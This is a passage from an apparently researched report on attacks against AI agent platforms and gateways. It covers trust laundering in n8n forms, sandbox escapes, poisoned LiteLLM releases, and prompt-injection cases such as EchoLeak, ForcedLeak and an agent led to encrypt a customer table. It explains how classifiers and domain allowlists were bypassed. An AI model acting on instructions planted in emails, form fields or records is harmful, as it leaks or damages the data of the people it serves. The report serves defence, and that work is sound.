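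They illustrate this with a four-step workflow. A public support form collects a name, an email address and a question, and everyone would agree that this text is untrusted. A code step then combines the stranger's text with the company's records, and the result is called "workflow data". A formatting step turns that into a reply, which is now called "processed data". The last step sends the reply using the company's stored credentials, and the outside service accepts it as a genuine request from the company.

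No one ever decided to trust the stranger. Security engineers use "taint" to mean a marker that data came from an untrusted source. This workflow doesn't carry the taint past the first handover, so the later steps could not take it into account even if their authors wanted them to.

Much of the text that travels this way is harmless, such as a customer's name in a greeting. The danger arises when a later step acts on the text, for example by using it as an email address, an instruction for a model or code. Cohen and Fogel's workflow is an illustration, and they did not count how many real workflows resemble it.

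Systems with several agents have the same weakness. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes pipelines in which separate agents retrieve information, analyse it and act on it. An agent may accept another's instructions or summaries without checking that the sender had the authority to issue them. An attacker who compromises an agent with few privileges can use it to send a forged message to one with more, which then acts on it. Summaries are especially easy to exploit because they restate a stranger's document in the words of the company's own agent. Platforms also tend to accept replies from the model provider without a signature to prove who wrote them.

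### CVE-2026-27493

A flaw in n8n's forms shows trust laundering within a single feature. Cohen and Fogel explain it with a two-page form whose second page thanks the customer by name. n8n prepared that page in two passes.

In the first pass, n8n evaluated the form author's expression, which amounted to "insert the name from page one here", and replaced it with whatever the customer had typed, treating that text as plain characters. In the second pass, n8n searched the resulting page for expressions and evaluated any it found. This would have been safe if the author had written everything on the page. But the page now included the customer's text, and n8n evaluated any expression in that text as though the author had written it.

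The flaw arose only when the two passes ran in sequence, so a reviewer who tested either one alone would have found nothing wrong. The first never ran the customer's text, and the second was meant for pages containing only the author's expressions. These forms are public, so an attacker needed no account.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27493 Detail* (2026), an expression injected through this flaw could reach only the data available to n8n's expressions, and running code on the server required a second flaw that escaped the sandbox. With one of the sandbox escapes that researchers found that winter, a visitor to a web form could run code in the same process as the credential store.

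The accounts differ on how common vulnerable forms would have been. Cohen and Fogel describe the thank-you page as something a business user would build without coding or seeing a security concern. According to NVD, the field also had to begin with an equals sign, which a designer had no practical reason to add and would probably have noticed. An attacker would have had to know of such a form or find one by chance.

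GitHub, which supplied the description to NVD, scored the flaw at 9.5 out of 10, and NVD had not added its own score. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27493* (2026) includes an assessment from 26 February, the day after publication, that lists the technical impact as "total" but exploitation as "none". The high score therefore reflects what the flaw could lead to when combined with another flaw, not evidence that attackers were using it.

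n8n's repair was to remove the second pass. Cohen and Fogel report that the forms kept all their features, because the first pass had already evaluated every expression the author intended. The second pass had been extending trust to the output of the first for no purpose at all.

### Approved scopes and signed contracts

An administrator could fairly object that this trust is explicit, because somebody created the database account, approved the permissions and signed the vendor's contract. The arrangement is also older than AI agents. Oracle's guide *Preserving User Identity in Multitiered Environments* describes "all-privileged middle tiers" that can perform every action for every user, and notes that some organisations are willing to accept them on internal systems. For the internet, it recommends a limited trust model, in which the database has the real user's identity and the middle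 tier has fewer privileges. A company that read this advice and kept the shared account made an explicit decision.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three libraries for building agents. None has built-in authorisation in its default configuration or claims to be an authorisation system, so the developer has to add authorisation checks. The Model Context Protocol did somewhat better because its rules tie each token to a particular server, but it does not require authority to narrow as one agent delegates to another.

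The objection is right about the connection itself, since the company knows that the platform can reach the database and has a record of who agreed. But that record does not necessarily cover each use of the connection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes choosing which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call, given its details, may run. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, the agent library LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let developers restrict the tools, but by default none checked the details of each call against a policy before running it.

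In one test on a simulated shop, a scripted model reply contained a request to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change after checking only that the account number had the right format. An administrator who had approved a tool for updating the payout account would have explicitly decided to allow the tool, but nobody would have decided whether to allow that account.

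Both studies examined LangGraph, and their findings on it support each other. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells authorisation software for agents, and Mellafe Zuvic's paper also promotes a control of its own. Dantuluri and Sundi ran their attack scenario only on LangGraph and relied on code inspection for CrewAI and AutoGen. Neither study covers finished products such as Agentforce or measures how many developers add the missing checks themselves.

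Approving a class of actions in advance can be a good decision, and companies already do it for people. A payroll clerk has a login to the salary table, and no manager signs off each query. But the clerk would probably hesitate if someone from the warehouse asked for everyone's pay, and the company relies on that hesitation when it grants the login. A platform with the clerk's permissions lacks this unwritten safeguard unless someone has built an equivalent check or the model happens to refuse.

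A signed contract does even less to settle how the platform uses its access. It can determine who pays after a breach, but it doesn't check tool calls before they run. Controlling access is harder still when several companies are involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government-funded study, that an organisation can govern the whole system only while it controls every agent in it. Once agents from several organisations share an environment, no single organisation can do so. Surapani and colleagues note that the service at the end of the chain may trust the platform that contacts it without any information about the person who made the request.

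Some agents have no approval on file. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for an assistant or script that can call tools but was never registered with the organisation. It may run on a shared key or on permissions an employee granted from their own account. They add that heavy approval procedures make the problem worse because employees avoid them.

Independent figures on how often companies list or review the access they have granted to platforms are hard to find. The nearest official evidence is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for which Ipsos questioned organisations between August and December 2025. Only 15% of businesses said they reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses, which are more likely to run orchestration platforms.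 Among businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had any practices in place to manage its security risks.

Both figures are indirect measures of how often companies review the access they grant. A company can review a supplier's security without checking what the supplier's software may do in its database, so the share that review this access could be below 48% even among large firms. The AI figure is biased low, because businesses that are only considering AI have little reason to have security practices for it yet. DSIT also found that 73% of businesses restrict administrator rights, while 30% monitor what users do. A company can restrict rights once, when it sets up an account, but monitoring takes continuing work.

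## How platforms are taken over

A company can restrict what each workflow may do and monitor how employees use the platform, but both controls depend on the platform's own software, so an attacker who controls that software can ignore them.

Takeover means control of the platform's running process or its credential store. Deceiving a model is not takeover, because the attacker can still use only the workflow's tools and depends on the model to call them. Control of the store can be nearly as useful as control of the process, because an attacker who also has the encryption key can decrypt the credentials on another machine.

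Attackers mostly take over a platform by exploiting a flaw in its code or by planting malicious code in software that the company then installs. A leaked or default key can also be enough.

### Platforms that run their users' code

n8n's expressions are one of several ways in which these products let users write code. Langflow's users can write whole components in Python, and LiteLLM lets administrators program their own guardrails, which are checks on the prompts and answers passing through the gateway.

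In most software, an outsider who can run code of their choice on the server has found a serious bug. Agent orchestration platforms are designed to run other people's code, so they rely on a login to stop strangers from submitting code and a sandbox to keep submitted code away from the rest of the process.

When the sandbox fails, anyone who can edit a workflow can control the platform. Cohen and Fogel point out that such an attacker looks like an ordinary workflow author, because the account is meant for writing expressions. When the login fails, a stranger can submit code as if they were a workflow author, and if the platform has no sandbox, that code can take control of it.

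### n8n's expression sandbox

n8n's expressions are fragments of JavaScript. Before running one, n8n parsed it into a tree showing how its parts fit together. It then looked for names that could lead outside the sandbox, such as the name of the object that controls the running program, and replaced them with harmless lookups in the workflow's own data.

n8n's code for replacing names covered 25 of the 72 syntax types in the standard description of JavaScript. It left a name unchanged if the name appeared directly inside one of the other 47.

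Cohen and Fogel reported their first sandbox escape on 21 December 2025, and n8n released a fix two days later. On 24 December they reported another, which used a different feature of the language. In January 2026 n8n released version 2.4.0 with nine security fixes that strengthened several parts of the sandbox. On 7 February Cohen and Fogel found a single expression that bypassed all nine fixes.

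The nine fixes checked what an expression did while it ran. The February escape succeeded earlier, while n8n was still rewriting names. It placed a dangerous name inside an ordinary piece of JavaScript syntax that was missing from the list of 25, so n8n left the name unchanged and the finished code referred to the real object. None of the later checks tested for that object.

n8n's code appeared to have protection against this kind of omission. TypeScript, the language it was written in, can warn programmers when a list of cases is incomplete. But the library that defined the syntax types had put this one outside the categories TypeScript was checking, so TypeScript treated the list as complete. n8n published a repair on 25 February, which added the missing type and blocked several dangerous names outright.

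The two CVEs that cover these escapes each have a CVSS score of 9.4, even though an attacker needs an account that can edit workflows. Combining an escape with the public-form flaw CVE-2026-27493 could remove that requirement. Other researchers found more escapes during the same months. The security firm JFrog published two in January, one from the separate sandbox that n8n used for Python code. Independent researchers disclosed another, CVE-2025-68613, which scored 9.9. CISA added that flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in March 2026.

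### Whether a blocklist can be made sound

Cohen and Fogel call this kind of sandbox, which blocks a list of dangerous constructs, unfixable. An attacker needs only one dangerous construct that the defender failed to list. JavaScript also keeps gaining new syntax, so a list that was once complete may later have gaps.

Other sandboxes have a similar history. Oracle deprecated Java's Security Manager after years of escapes and repairs. vm2, once the most popular sandbox for server-side JavaScript, was deprecated in 2023 after repeated escapes, and a revived version failed again in 2026. Jinja2, the template language that Airflow uses, needed a second repair within months because researchers had found a way around the first.

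AI also makes such gaps easier to find. Cohen and Fogel found the February escape by having a language model write candidate escapes for syntax missing from n8n's list. They estimate that working through all 47 types would take hours rather than months. If they are right, defenders can no longer rely on attackers lacking the patience to search a blocklist for gaps.

The figure of 25 out of 72 makes the sandbox look weaker than it was. The 72 types include import and export declarations, which cannot occur inside an expression. Cohen and Fogel rate 31 of the 47 missing types as low risk and only two as critical. They report one confirmed escape among the 47 and say they did not test the other 46 individually, but elsewhere in the paper they describe testing candidates for every missing type.

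Repeated escapes also do not prove that every such list must fail. The February omission was dangerous because n8n allowed any syntax it did not recognise. If it had rejected unfamiliar syntax, the expression would have failed, and later additions to JavaScript would not have opened new gaps. Cohen and Fogel recommend that the sandbox permit only a short list of syntax.

Their own evidence suggests that an allowlist can fail too. They classify expr-eval, a library designed to evaluate expressions safely, as an allowlist evaluator, but in 2025 it had a serious flaw that spread to thousands of AI applications through LangChain's JavaScript version.

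"Unfixable" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. But neither kind of list has proved reliable enough to be the only barrier between an author's code and a company's keys. Cohen and Fogel make the same point about allowlists, which they would combine with a separate process or another form of isolation. n8n's newer isolated engine is a step in that direction.

### Langflow and Flowise

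Langflow's server has to accept Python code because its users build agents from Python components. CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in the feature that checked whether a component's code was valid. The check executed part of the code and did not require a login. Langflow added a login requirement in version 1.3.0, and in May 2025 CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

A similar problem appeared in Langflow in March 2026. Langflow lets authors publish flows for visitors who have no account. In CVE-2026-33017, the feature that prepared a public flow also accepted a replacement definition from the visitor and ran the code in it. Langflow could not fix this by requiring a login, because public flows are meant to work without one. The cloud security firm Sysdig reported the first attacks about 20 hours after the flaw became public. The intruders searched for environment variables, configuration files and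 databases that might contain keys.

On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks exploiting CVE-2026-0768, which also let people without an account run Python code on the server.

Two more critical Langflow flaws followed in October, both with a CVSS score of 9.8. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), CVE-2026-93680 lets an outsider bypass authentication and CVE-2026-110186 lets an outsider run code. Both affect versions 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0, which fixes them, came out on 22 October. IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin about the flaws on 28 October.

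The same bulletin attributes one flaw to an incomplete repair of Langflow's automatic login. When automatic login is on, Langflow treats every visitor as a superuser without asking for a password. It was on by default in version 1.12.8, although a comment in the code warned that it was only for development. Version 1.13.0 turns it off. Langflow released both versions on the same day, so a company that chose the latest update in the older series would still have had both critical flaws.

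The Hacker News reported that, as of 30 October, CISA's catalogue listed six other Langflow flaws but neither of the October ones. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak reassurance, because CISA's latest Langflow entry at that point dated from August, before Arghire reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768. The public attack-testing toolkit Metasploit already had a module for the authentication bypass. The module connects to a server without credentials and lists the available tools, but does not run code.

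The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attacks varies widely. CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise, has the maximum severity score of 10. Flowise users can connect an agent to an outside tool server by pasting in the server's settings, and Flowise ran the pasted text as JavaScript with access to the operating system. Flowise fixed this in version 3.0.6, and the flaw became public in September 2025. The vulnerability intelligence firm VulnCheck reported the first known attacks in April 2026. Flowise users therefore had about six months to install the update, while Langflow users had less than a day in March.

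None of these attacks requires a model, but exploiting other flaws in Langflow and Flowise does, because the attacker reaches the vulnerable code by sending a prompt.

### Flaws in a model gateway

A model gateway stores keys for every AI provider a company uses, so it can be a valuable target even if it has no access to production databases. LiteLLM's gateway has had flaws that expose those keys in several ways.

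*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication. An intruder with the default key could exploit CVE-2026-59821, a flaw in the custom guardrails that check prompts and answers, to run code with full control of the machine. Wiz also found that CVE-2026-59822 let a caller open a session with the gateway's tool server using any made-up token, and confirmed that this worked on hundreds of gateways.

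Another flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was in LiteLLM's check on callers' keys. LiteLLM describes it as an SQL injection, meaning that text from a caller could become part of a command to the gateway's database. Such a flaw is especially serious in this check, which runs before the gateway knows whether the caller has a valid key. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.7.

Exploiting CVE-2026-84377 requires an account but no control of the process or the database. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* explains that any authenticated user could redirect an outgoing request to an address of their choice. The gateway would then send the real provider key there. An employee given one of the gateway's virtual keys, with a small monthly budget, could obtain the provider key this way.

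The gateway inspected requests for attempts to change the destination, but it missed some places where a caller could specify a new one, such as a nested field. This is a clear case of the confused deputy, because the employee was allowed to use the gateway and the gateway was allowed to use the key. The flaw defeats the purpose of virtual keys, since the employee can use the provider's key directly, without the gateway's budget or logs. SentinelOne also warns that the flaw could expose other secrets and give access to internal services. LiteLLM fixed it in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

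### The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts code into software that a company trusts, and the company installs it. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the company's own installation, and a company that installs updates quickly may be more exposed than one that waits.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which most Python software is installed. The attack probably began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. Akamai, which sells security services, reports that a group called TeamPCP used a stolen access token on 19 March to insert malicious code into 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's component for GitHub's build system. Any company whose build process used that component could have run the attacker's code.

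LiteLLM's release credentials were exposed through Trivy, a scanner it used to check its own releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say that all the steps in the build process shared one environment, where each could access long-lived passwords for publishing software. Trivy apparently had access to all of these passwords, although it needed none of them. LiteLLM had also not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so the build process could download a compromised one.

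The attacker could use these credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. The company found no malicious code in its main source repository, so a customer inspecting the public source code would have seen nothing wrong.

The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In version 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis from an AI security firm, found that the malware collected environment variables, login keys for other servers, cloud credentials, secrets from Kubernetes (software that manages groups of servers), cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that the attacker had registered the day before and that looked like LiteLLM's own. It also installed a program that could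 fetch more malware, and on Kubernetes it tried to spread to every server in the group.

Willison (2026) lists many of the files the malware looked for, including password files and command histories for several kinds of database. On a machine running the gateway, the malware could therefore have collected the AI providers' keys along with credentials for production data.

Accounts differ on how long the LiteLLM releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while the Python Package Index (PyPI) *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because its staff carried out the quarantine, and the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, well after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. LiteLLM advised people to check any installation made before 16:00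 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two releases. It estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version instead of a pinned one, which explains how the malware spread so widely and quickly. Some affected companies may never have chosen LiteLLM, since agent frameworks and other tools install it as a dependency.

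The malware did not reach customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program and the other software it needs. LiteLLM says this was because the image used pinned dependencies and did not take LiteLLM from PyPI. A customer who had built their own image that day from the latest PyPI version would have received the malware.

Luck may also have played a part. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same environment as those for PyPI. The attacker may therefore have had the access needed to replace the official image and not used it.

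### A second compromise, through an agent platform

In October an attacker did poison the official LiteLLM image, this time getting in through the company's own agent orchestration platform. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, which Wang (2026) wrote with the company's director of security, traces the attack to a mistake made five months earlier.

On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to the company's agent platform. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but it never revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the platform.

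The platform was an experimental system that stored a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents needed only permission to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so anyone who took over the platform could control all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The token also bypassed the extra identity check that GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions, because GitHub had issued it after the owner completed that check.

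The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs on LiteLLM's build system and collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. A first attempt to tamper with the release process failed because the attacker could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's authority to switch off the restriction.

Releases normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and believes the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention.

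The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared on 21 October. The security firm SafeDep found that the malware took the provider keys from the gateway's database, in addition to the kinds of secrets stolen in March (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). Several of the Docker labels that customers use to get the current version pointed to poisoned images.

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build process and began signing its Docker images so that customers could verify their origin. These measures did not help in October because, as LiteLLM acknowledged, its own pipeline built and signed the malicious release. A signature can show that software came through the official process, but not that the people who used the process were authorized.

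| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Likely source of the publishing access | Credentials exposed to a compromised Trivy scanner | GitHub owner's token stored on LiteLLM's agent platform |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Not affected | Poisoned for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

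Martin (2026) cites Wiz for the October download figure in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

### How much harm is confirmed

A high CVSS score shows only how far an attack could reach, and even an entry in CISA's catalogue doesn't show how many companies lost data or how much they lost.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that intruders on Wiz's decoy servers stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. These were real attacks, and they provide some information about what attackers want. But decoy servers have no real customers, so they cannot show how often an intruder uses a stolen key to reach a company's production data.

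Download counts are no better as a measure of harm. One company's automated build system can download the same package hundreds of times, and some of those downloads may go to machines with no valuable secrets. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) put the number of affected organisations at more than 2,500, but despite the title, its summary says only that the malicious releases "may have exposed" their credentials. Few of these organisations have publicly described a loss. One of them, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, has confirmed a breach connected with the March releases.

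There is direct evidence that someone tried the credentials stolen in October. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing victims' Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz associates this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave the owners with the bill. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

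That silence could mean that few organisations suffered serious harm, or that victims did not trace the harm to its source or did not disclose it. An attacker with a stolen key logs in as its owner would, often to a different system from the one that leaked the key. A company may see an unusual bill or a strange database query months later and never connect it with a package it installed for two hours in October. Companies that make the connection may have no legal duty to disclose the breach.

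The best-documented victim is LiteLLM. Its investigators traced the attacker from the agent platform to the GitHub token, then to the engineers' accounts and the public release. They also found attempts to collect keys, mostly for AI models, from several other internal systems. Wang writes that the company believes it has identified every token the attacker could have reached, but it decided to revoke all the others as well.

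## Prompt injection through the platform

Someone without a key to an agent platform can affect what it does by writing text that its model reads and follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The attacker who entered LiteLLM's agent platform in October, by contrast, needed a master key.

Prompt injection through the platform takes two forms, which call for different defences. In the first, hostile content, the platform works as its owner intended and delivers a stranger's text to the model from an email, a web form or a database row. In the second, rewritten instructions, an attacker changes the operator's text, such as a tool description or the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), so that the model receives the attacker's words as if the operator had written them.

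| | Hostile content | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to send text, such as a public form | The ability to change stored prompts or tool descriptions |
| Where the text reaches the model | Among the data for one task | Among the operator's instructions |
| Conversations affected | Those in which the model reads the text | All that use the altered prompt or tool |
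| A filter on user input | May block it | Never receives it |

### What a filter can catch

One defence against hostile content is a classifier, a program that is trained on examples of attacks and screens text before the model receives it. Microsoft's is called Prompt Shields. A classifier can work because a stranger's email or form entry has to pass through the platform to reach the model.

A filter has trouble with text that is harmful in one setting and harmless in another. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file. If the user wants old files cleared away, the agent should follow it, but following the same instruction from a stranger could destroy data. A filter that blocks every such instruction also blocks the clean-up. They therefore define indirect prompt injection by two conditions, neither of which can be judged from the wording alone: the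 agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

A rewritten system prompt avoids this screening because the platform loads it from its own storage and joins it to a user's message that may already have passed the filter. Screening the system prompt too would achieve little, since a system prompt is supposed to consist of instructions. An attacker who controls the platform's process can also turn the filter off.

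The definitions of Siu and colleagues do not fit well when an attacker has rewritten the system prompt. Siu and colleagues count system processes among the authenticated sources, and they judge a user's request against higher-privilege instructions such as the system prompt. The attacker's text therefore counts as authenticated, and everyone else's requests are judged against it. Their threat model excludes attackers who modify code directly.

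Whoever runs an outside tool server writes its tool descriptions, so these can change without a break-in. The model receives them alongside the operator's instructions. Microsoft (2025) warned developers that a tool may change after a user approves it and then do things it did not originally declare, such as exfiltrating data. A company that reads a description only when it first approves the tool would miss a later change.

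### A hostile note in the refund workflow

Suppose someone places a small order with the online shop and, in the delivery notes, writes instructions for whoever handles it. The checkout saves the note with the order, as it should. Weeks later, the same person uses the contact form to ask about a refund.

The platform screens the message from the form and lets it through because there is nothing wrong with it. The model requests the order record, and the platform returns it, including the note. Every part has worked correctly so far. If the model treats the note as information about a delivery, it drafts a normal reply, but if it treats the note as an instruction, it may look up other customers' orders and include their details in the email.

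The model could not look up other orders if the shop's own code supplied the order number, as OpenAI advises. Fixing the email's recipient in advance would not help, because the attacker is the customer who receives the reply. During the attack, the database would record more lookups than a refund normally takes, under the platform's usual login.

The shop could also screen database records, but a developer might see no reason to, since the records come from the shop's own system. Siu and colleagues similarly treat the database of the user's pantry as an authenticated source in their example of a cooking assistant. That label describes the system that stores the text, not the person who wrote it, so the stranger's note would pass the check if the shop labelled its order database the same way.

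Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The refund workflow meets all three because it can read the order table, takes in delivery notes, and sends mail. A company can't easily remove any of them without losing the service the workflow provides.

### EchoLeak

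Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could have stolen that information by sending an employee one email. Ravia headed Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sold protection for AI systems.

The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot about something close to a topic in the email. Copilot searches for material related to each question and adds it to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia's team wrote a long email covering many topics that employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would retrieve part of it in response to a range of questions. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

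Microsoft had a classifier to stop such emails. Ravia's team got past it by phrasing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioning AI. Companies routinely email each other instructions, so a classifier strict enough to block this email might also have blocked ordinary business mail. Ravia adds that classifiers need good collections of real attacks for training, and that these are scarce.

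The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, retrieved documents and preloaded details such as names. The attacker did not need to know what was there, because the email had the model choose the most sensitive item.

The attack used an image to get the data out. A browser loads an image by sending a request to its address, so if the model writes stolen text into the address, the request delivers that text to whoever runs the server. Microsoft had two protections against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser also refused to load images from domains outside an approved list. Ravia's team found that a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request, so the stolen text reached the attacker through that service.

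Copilot could read only what the employee could, but the email's sender had no rights in the company, so all of that access was elevated trust relative to the sender.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft assigned it CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Ravia's account shows that the attack worked but gives no figure for how often Copilot retrieved the email or followed its instructions.

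Microsoft has since fixed another flaw in the same product. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a command-injection flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot over a network. Microsoft used nearly the same wording for EchoLeak, but the new description does not explain how the attack worked, so the two may have had little in common technically.

### ForcedLeak

The same design worked against Salesforce Agentforce a few months later. Salesforce customers can put a form on their websites for people interested in their products, and each submission becomes a "lead", a record of a possible customer. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, chose the form's description field for the attack because it had room for long, multi-step instructions.

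The text stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the new lead. Agentforce then followed the stranger's instructions along with the employee's, and searched the company's customer records for sensitive information about leads. Noma had earlier found that Agentforce would answer general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data, and took this as a sign that the agent had few limits on what it would do.

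The attack sent the data out in an image URL, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the domain was for sale for as little as $5. A list of approved domains is safe only while the company still owns or checks every domain on it.

Noma reported the flaw, which had a CVSS score of 9.4, on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain, and on 8 September it began preventing Agentforce from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. In its alert, Salesforce described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce therefore assumed that strangers would sometimes succeed in instructing the model, and blocked the route they would then use to extract data.

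Salesforce also made some actions wait for a person's approval. Its *Security Advisories* list two changes from August 2025, both intended to reduce the risk of prompt injection. They cover ten standard actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details. Requiring approval would help against a hostile note that led an agent to cancel orders, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which only read records and displayed an image.

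### An attack that stays inside the database

Blocking every route by which data could leave does not prevent an attacker from damaging it. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes a demonstration by the security firm Trend Micro in which an agent with access to a PostgreSQL database sorted customers' support tickets. One ticket contained hidden instructions. The agent turned them into database commands that encrypted the email column of the customers table, so that only the attacker could decrypt the addresses.

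Ransomware attackers normally have to run a malicious program on the victim's machine, and security products look for such programs. Here the agent used the database's own encryption library, so there was no malicious program to find. Park calls the general method "return-to-tool," in which a stranger's text leads the agent to use its approved tools against the company it serves.

Park argues that conventional monitoring has nothing unusual to flag in these attacks, because the agent uses its own account and approved tools. This is true if the monitoring covers only logins and tool names. But an agent that sorts tickets has no reason to change every row of the customers table, and a limit on how many rows one command can change would have blocked that change.

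The demonstration also required an account with more access than the job needed, since sorting tickets does not involve overwriting customers' email addresses. A read-only account could not have encrypted anything. Park writes that role-based permissions control which tables an agent may use but not which rows. Databases can restrict rows too, as Oracle's expense claims example showed.

However, a company has to be sure that "read-only" access really is read-only. Park reports that a packaged connector for PostgreSQL had a publicly known flaw that let callers bypass its read-only mode. Users had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times before it disappeared from the software library Docker Hub, shortly after Trend Micro reported the flaw in January 2026. An employee would be unlikely to type the commands that triggered the flaw, but an agent could send them because a support ticket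 described them. A database account without write permission would have protected the data despite the flaw.

### From a prompt to control of the server

In all of these attacks, the attacker could use only the tools that the workflow offered. A tool that runs code can remove that limit, as the Python components described in IBM's bulletin did. Two other flaws from 2026 involved code that the model itself wrote.

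Flowise's CSV Agent, which works with spreadsheet data, has a model write Python code and then runs it. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) explains CVE-2026-70477, a flaw in this component:

1. An attacker sends data to a workflow that uses the CSV Agent.
2. The model follows instructions in the data and writes malicious Python.
3. Flowise checks the code against a list of forbidden constructs, which the attacker's code avoids.
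4. Flowise runs the code on its server without a proper sandbox.

A flaw in Flowise, with a CVSS score of 9.8, let attackers run code without an account. The code ran with the access of the Flowise service, which could include stored secrets, files and connected systems. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.3.

Once the model had turned the attacker's data into Python, Flowise treated the code as the agent's own work, a form of trust laundering. The only remaining barrier was the check in the third step, a blocklist like the one that failed repeatedly in n8n.

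Langflow had a related flaw in its built-in assistant, which writes workflow components for users. With CVE-2026-110193, an attacker could lead the assistant to write a component containing operating-system commands and submit it to the server. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, gives the CVSS score as 8.8 and notes that the attacker needed only a low-privilege account. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.13.0, along with the two critical flaws that required no account.

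An attacker who uses these flaws to take control of the server through hostile content in one spreadsheet may also be able to edit the prompts of every workflow on it. The attacker would then no longer have to get text past a filter or wait for the model to read a particular record.

### Lilli's system prompts

If a platform keeps its prompts in a database that an attacker can change, the attacker can rewrite the instructions without controlling the server. In March 2026 a security company reported finding this weakness at the consulting firm McKinsey, whose internal assistant, Lilli, answers employees' questions using the firm's documents and research.

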